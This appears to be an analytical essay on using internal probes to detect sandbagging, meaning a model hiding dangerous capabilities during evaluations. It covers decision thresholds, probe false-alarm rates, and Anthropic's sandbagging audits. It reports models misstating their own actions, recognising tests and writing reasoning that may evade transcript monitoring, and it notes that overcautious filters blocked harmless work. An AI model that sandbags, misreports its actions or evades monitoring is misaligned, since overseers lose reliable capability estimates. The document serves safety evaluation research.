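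The developer should use several kinds of decoder, such as a linear answer probe, a probe that reads the answer options separately, and a decoder that writes text. The developer could measure the accuracy of the decoder that writes text by counting the option whose text it gives the highest probability as its answer. Each decoder needs its own text-only baseline. If only the largest decoder gives a high reading, the developer should investigate with fine-tuning before dismissing the result as a false alarm.

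Finally, the developer should not train the model against the reading or use it to choose between model versions. Google similarly avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a passage of its report quoted by thezvi. A developer that has already used the reading in either way should treat the affected probe as part of the training process and measure the model with different decoders.

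Even with these safeguards, the value of a low reading depends on how often the protocol misses hidden ability. Suppose the developer initially sees a 20% chance that the model has hidden ability above the threshold, and that 95% of models without such ability get a low reading. If the protocol misses hidden ability 26% of the time, a low reading reduces the 20% to about 6%:

(0.20 × 0.26) / (0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.06.

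If a probe misses hidden ability 90% of the time, as a linear probe might after some kinds of unlearning, there is still about a 19% chance that a model with a low reading has the capability. A developer who has only the low reading can't tell how often the probe misses hidden ability, so a low reading alone should not clear a model.

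## How should a probe reading enter the decision when underestimating is the costlier error?

After a high probe reading, a developer still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. The extra correct answers may come from hidden ability or from a shortcut in the test, and the developer may have to choose safeguards before it finds out which. It can base that choice on how likely the model is to be above the threshold and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

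### How likely must danger be?

Let *F* now stand for the cost of a false alarm and *M* for the cost of a miss, which means ordinary safeguards on a model above the threshold. If *p* is the probability that the model is above the threshold, applying the stricter safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *pM*. The stricter safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when

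*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict a model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. This means restricting many models that are very probably safe.

*M* and *F* both depend on what the threshold triggers. *M* includes only the harm that the stricter safeguards would prevent, so it is smaller if people can easily get around them. *F* is small if the developer only has to filter out risky requests, and large if it has to stop work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Suppose *F* is ten times as large for a needless pause as for needless filters, and both would prevent the same harm. The bar for pausing would be 10/(10 + 20), or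 33%, so a 10% chance of danger would justify the filters but not the pause.

A pause may also harm the public. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is right, a false alarm that makes a careful developer pause also reduces safety, which makes *F* larger.

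### What a high reading adds

Suppose a developer has tried its probe on models whose real abilities it knows, and a high reading occurred in 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Before probing a new model, it thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is above the threshold. After a high reading, the probability is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.084.

This is above the 4.8% threshold, so the developer should apply the stricter safeguards. If the developer had started from 1%, the same reading would have raised the probability to only 4.3%, and the ordinary safeguards would still be the better choice.

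The calculation is simpler with odds. A high reading multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, and the bar in odds is *F*/*M*, or 1 to 20. A high reading therefore clears the bar if the initial odds are better than 1 to 90, a probability of about 1.1%. Nobody can tell whether the chance that a new model is hiding a dangerous ability is 1% or 2%, so whether the reading clears the bar depends on a guess.

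Even if the probe works as described, most of its alarms will be false. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, it would on average flag 4.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. The developer should still act on the alarms, because 19% of the flagged models are dangerous, which is four times the bar for acting.

In this group, the initial probability of 5% is already slightly above the bar for stricter safeguards. A developer without a probe should therefore apply them to all 100 models, which means a loss of 95*F* from false alarms. If it had a probe and acted on both high and low readings, the total would fall to 29*F*, with 19*F* from false alarms and 10*F* from missing, on average, half a dangerous model. The whole reduction comes from trusting low readings. If the probe missed 90% of dangerous models instead of 10%, as a linear probe might after some kinds of unlearning, the total would be 109*F*,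 which is worse than having no probe.

The rule max(*B*, *P*) ≥ *T* gives up this saving, since a low reading can never lower the estimate. That asymmetry can't be justified by underestimating being the worse error, because the 4.8% bar already accounts for that. A better justification is that the developer benefits from a low reading and doesn't know how often its probe misses hidden ability.

An uninformative probe reading stays uninformative even when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose the wording of a test reveals so many answers that 90% of safe models get a high reading, the same share as dangerous models. A high reading then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 1, so a 2% probability stays at 2%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for stricter safeguards falls to about 1%. The developer should then apply them, but the probability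 was already above that threshold before it used the probe.

How much a high reading should raise the estimated risk therefore depends heavily on how often safe models produce one. If better controls for shortcuts reduced that rate from 20% to 2%, a high reading would multiply the odds of danger by 45 instead of 4.5, raising an initial probability of 2% to 48%. If the developer instead improved the probe until it gave a high reading for every dangerous model, the multiplier would rise only from 4.5 to 5.

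The 90% and 20% are invented. A developer could estimate the first from models it has trained to hide knowledge and the second from honest models. The second might well be below 20% on science questions, because Park and colleagues found almost no gap there. The first is harder to estimate, because a model that sandbags without being trained to may not resemble the ones researchers have locked.

### Five ways to use the reading

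The developer in the running example has a behavioural score of 45%, a probe reading of 70% and a threshold of 60%. It could use the reading in at least five ways.

| Use of the reading | Result for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Replace the behavioural score | The model counts as above the threshold |
| Widen the safety margin | The result depends on how much of the 25-point gap counts |
| Trigger fine-tuning elicitation | The developer trains the model on the task and decides afterwards |
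| Block a claim that the model is safe | The developer can't record the model as below the threshold until it has explained the gap |
| Ignore it | The model counts as below the threshold |

The original proposal is to replace the score with the probe reading. Its main advantage is that the developer fixes the rule in advance, so nobody with a release date to meet can decide later that a 25-point gap is harmless. But every false alarm then leads to full safeguards and may delay a useful release. The rule also compares the probe reading with a threshold that the developer may have based on earlier models' answers, and a probe may detect information that a model can't express in its answers.

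Frequent false alarms could also make the threshold less credible. If four in five alarms are false, the people who investigate them may come to expect an innocent explanation and accept one too easily when the model is dangerous. Because high readings are a burden to the developer, it also has a strong reason to prefer a weak probe.

A less drastic rule counts only part of the gap. When *P* is above *B*, the developer treats the threshold as reached if

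*B* + *w*(*P* − *B*) ≥ *T*,

where *w* is a number from 0 to 1. With *w* at 0 the reading has no effect, and with *w* at 1 it replaces the score. The invented model reaches 60% if *w* is at least 0.6. Under this rule a small gap has a small effect, which suits a developer that trusts its probe only somewhat.

The difficulty is choosing *w*. When Park and colleagues pushed their probe's answers into honest models, one model's score rose by about a quarter of the gap and another's by 86%. Those shares fall on either side of 0.6, so the experiment doesn't settle what to do with the invented model. The developer could avoid the problem by letting a high reading trigger lighter measures, such as closer monitoring, before the full threshold. Anthropic suggests something similar for automated AI research, with earlier or more easily measured thresholds that could trigger less demanding protections.

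Fine-tuning elicitation is often worth its cost even when the developer can't tell whether the model is above or below the bar. Suppose it finds hidden ability in 90% of dangerous models and wrongly suggests it in 10% of safe ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. The table shows the average loss from each choice after a high reading, in units of *F*, excluding the cost of fine-tuning.

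| Initial probability of danger | After a high reading | Ordinary safeguards | Stricter safeguards | Fine-tune first and follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 8.4% | 1.68 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

Without fine-tuning, the best choice differs between the two rows. Fine-tuning saves the developer about two-thirds of *F* in either case, so the developer should run the fine-tuning test if it costs less than that. The saving would be smaller if the fine-tuned model had learned the same shortcut as the probe.

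Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it may skip expensive investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. A high probe reading on such a model would be a reason to reconsider, since the developer could be less sure that further testing would change nothing.

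Letting the probe reading block a claim of safety is a weaker response than letting it replace the score. The developer doesn't have to say the invented model is above the threshold, but it can't say the model is below until it has explained the 25-point gap. This suits a framework that asks for an argument instead of a score. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. An unexplained reading of 70% undermines that argument if the argument depends on the model's ignorance, but matters much less if it depends on filters that would also stop a knowledgeable model.

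The drawback is that the investigation may never end. A useful model could be held back for months over an unexplained probe reading, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The developer would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if there is still no explanation by then. Someone other than the developer should also judge whether the explanation is good enough. Anthropic's policy already describes suitable reviewers for its risk reports, who should know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead and have no financial interest in the company.

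Ignoring a high probe reading can lead to a higher expected loss than applying stricter safeguards at once, although there is a reasonable case for ignoring probe readings altogether. Researchers have tested answer probes mostly on small open models, a reading would rarely change the decision about an honest model, and outsiders can check a behavioural score more easily. But a 25-point gap between the probe reading and the behavioural score is far from typical of honest models on science questions. If the initial probability of danger is 2%, ignoring the high reading has an expected loss of 1.68*F*, compared with 0.92*F* for applying the stricter safeguards at once.

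For the invented model, the developer should probably combine several of these uses. It should first check the reading against a text-only classifier and the other controls for shortcuts. If the gap remains, it should fine-tune the model and not claim in the meantime that the model is below the threshold. If it wants to release the model before it has an answer, it should apply the stricter safeguards provisionally. The reading then replaces the score only while the question is open, so a false alarm leads to at most a few weeks or months of unnecessary restrictions.

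### What Anthropic counts toward a threshold

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe abilities and don't set a test score. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. So these thresholds have no equivalent of the 60% to compare a probe reading with.

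This gives the company a lot of discretion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates keep rising, and nobody outside the company knows how high they must be to change the decision. Adding a probe reading could make things worse, because the developer could cite it when convenient and dismiss it otherwise.

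For these two thresholds, Anthropic lists evidence on Mythos 5.1 from sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to misuse the model, a planning exercise with biologists, and automated tests. None of it is a probe reading. Only one of the automated tests, a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images, has a format that suits an answer probe. Anthropic considers a score on this test notable if it matches the experts' average of 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, which was already notable, so even a perfect probe would have made no difference.

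A probe would have helped little with the CB-2 decision either. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below that threshold because it rarely had novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These weaknesses appear in long, open-ended work, which has no answer key. In a review of the decision, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's assessment focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers, because the company already treats several models as having reached the lower threshold. Probes are more relevant to a developer whose models' scores on tests of factual knowledge are still below the level that concerns it.

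Anthropic's main way of avoiding misleadingly low scores is to test a helpful-only version of the model. For Mythos 5.1, it used an earlier helpful-only version on tests where refusals would have lowered the score. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous or dual-use biology tasks, but Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

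The company had a model grade 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version's biology tests and 300 from Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity tests for sandbagging. None scored above 1 out of 10. If the grader catches every visible case and the sample is random, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the biology transcripts contain visible sandbagging. The audit can't set an upper limit on how common sandbagging is when it leaves no trace in the text.

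According to thezvi, Anthropic trusts transcripts because a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at some point. This assumption looks less safe for the newest models. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Both findings make a measurement that doesn't depend on the model's text more valuable, though neither shows that a model sandbagged.

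One of the main claims in the safety case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. The report also lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. An unexpected reading from inside the model could be evidence against the claim. But covert action is another open-ended task, so an answer probe could test only the knowledge behind it.

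### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Anthropic examines its models' hidden states mainly to judge the models' intentions. It experimented with activation oracles and two other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which was meant to determine whether the model was likely to behave badly. Under its current policy, it plans to make interpretability a meaningful part of such assessments once models can automate AI research.

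For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a hidden state into a written explanation. Another Claude model used it to look for differences between the tested model's hidden states and what it had written. In one case, the model claimed to have run a simulation of a computer game, but the explanations suggested it knew it had not. In other cases, the model appeared to believe it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

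A similar search might reveal that a model recognised a dangerous-capability test and chose to fail it. But Anthropic used only transcripts for its sandbagging audit, and even a successful search wouldn't give the developer an accuracy figure. The hidden states also came from an early version of the model, mostly from conversations that monitoring had flagged, so they weren't a representative sample of the final model's behaviour.

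An answer probe is easier to check than a tool that reports what a model was thinking, because a developer can compare the probe's predictions with an answer key. There is usually no such key for a model's thoughts. But nobody has shown that answer probes are reliable enough to replace the behavioural score in a frontier model. Until somebody does, developers can more safely use them to decide what to investigate further.

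### Safeguards without proof

Developers don't need proof of a dangerous capability before they act. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because its tests on biological and other weapons could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help that called for them, even though no test had clearly shown that it would.

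The company has continued to do this. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. It therefore gave Mythos 5.1 filters, limits on who can bypass them, rewards for finding weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic has added protections for a threshold even when it believed a model had not reached it. It judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still restricted access to biology research that could have dangerous uses, because the model was so advanced in this area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same judgement and the same expanded biology safeguards. A developer can therefore add safeguards without declaring a threshold crossed, and a high probe reading could justify doing so.

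Evidence about future progress can also count toward a threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if the company can "observe or expect" progress at double the usual rate, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. According to thezvi, METR estimated the actual speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of METR's 100 refits, the estimate was 2 or higher.

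The 32% only approximates the probability that the threshold had been reached, because the refits capture only some of the uncertainty and the estimate concerned a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2. Taken as that probability, it would be far above a bar of 4.8%. Anthropic nevertheless concluded in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. According to thezvi, the company disclosed a day after the release that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on what it expected of future models. The disclosure was in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public.

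This precedent helps the case for probes because Anthropic counted an ability that it expected but had not yet observed, and a probe reading is also evidence of an ability that the model has not shown. But Anthropic based its forecast on a measured trend in its own progress, and there is no comparable record of models with high probe readings later proving to have the ability.

Anthropic has also declined to act on a high score that it didn't trust. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated influence campaign and scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from one another. A developer could reasonably call a probe reading inconclusive if a text-only classifier can match it. A developer that can't name a defect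 like these would be ignoring the reading by calling it inconclusive.

### When safeguards become cheaper

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because its precautionary filters had stopped too much harmless work. The company continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. For cybersecurity, it chose a wider safety margin for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and accepted that some harmless requests would be blocked while it worked to make the filters more accurate.

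A developer can reduce the harm from overestimating a model's capabilities without weakening its protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong filters and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, the user gets an answer from a less capable model. If a probe wrongly put a model released this way above a threshold, many legitimate users could still do their work.

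More accurate filters help as well. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, as Help Net Security reports, and Anthropic says that the safeguards are equally robust. If the cost of a false alarm fell in the same proportion while the cost of a miss stayed the same, the bar would drop from 4.8% to

0.45 / (0.45 + 20) ≈ 2.2%.

The developer whose estimated chance of danger rose from 1% to 4.3% after a high reading should then apply the stricter safeguards, even though it has no further evidence about its model.
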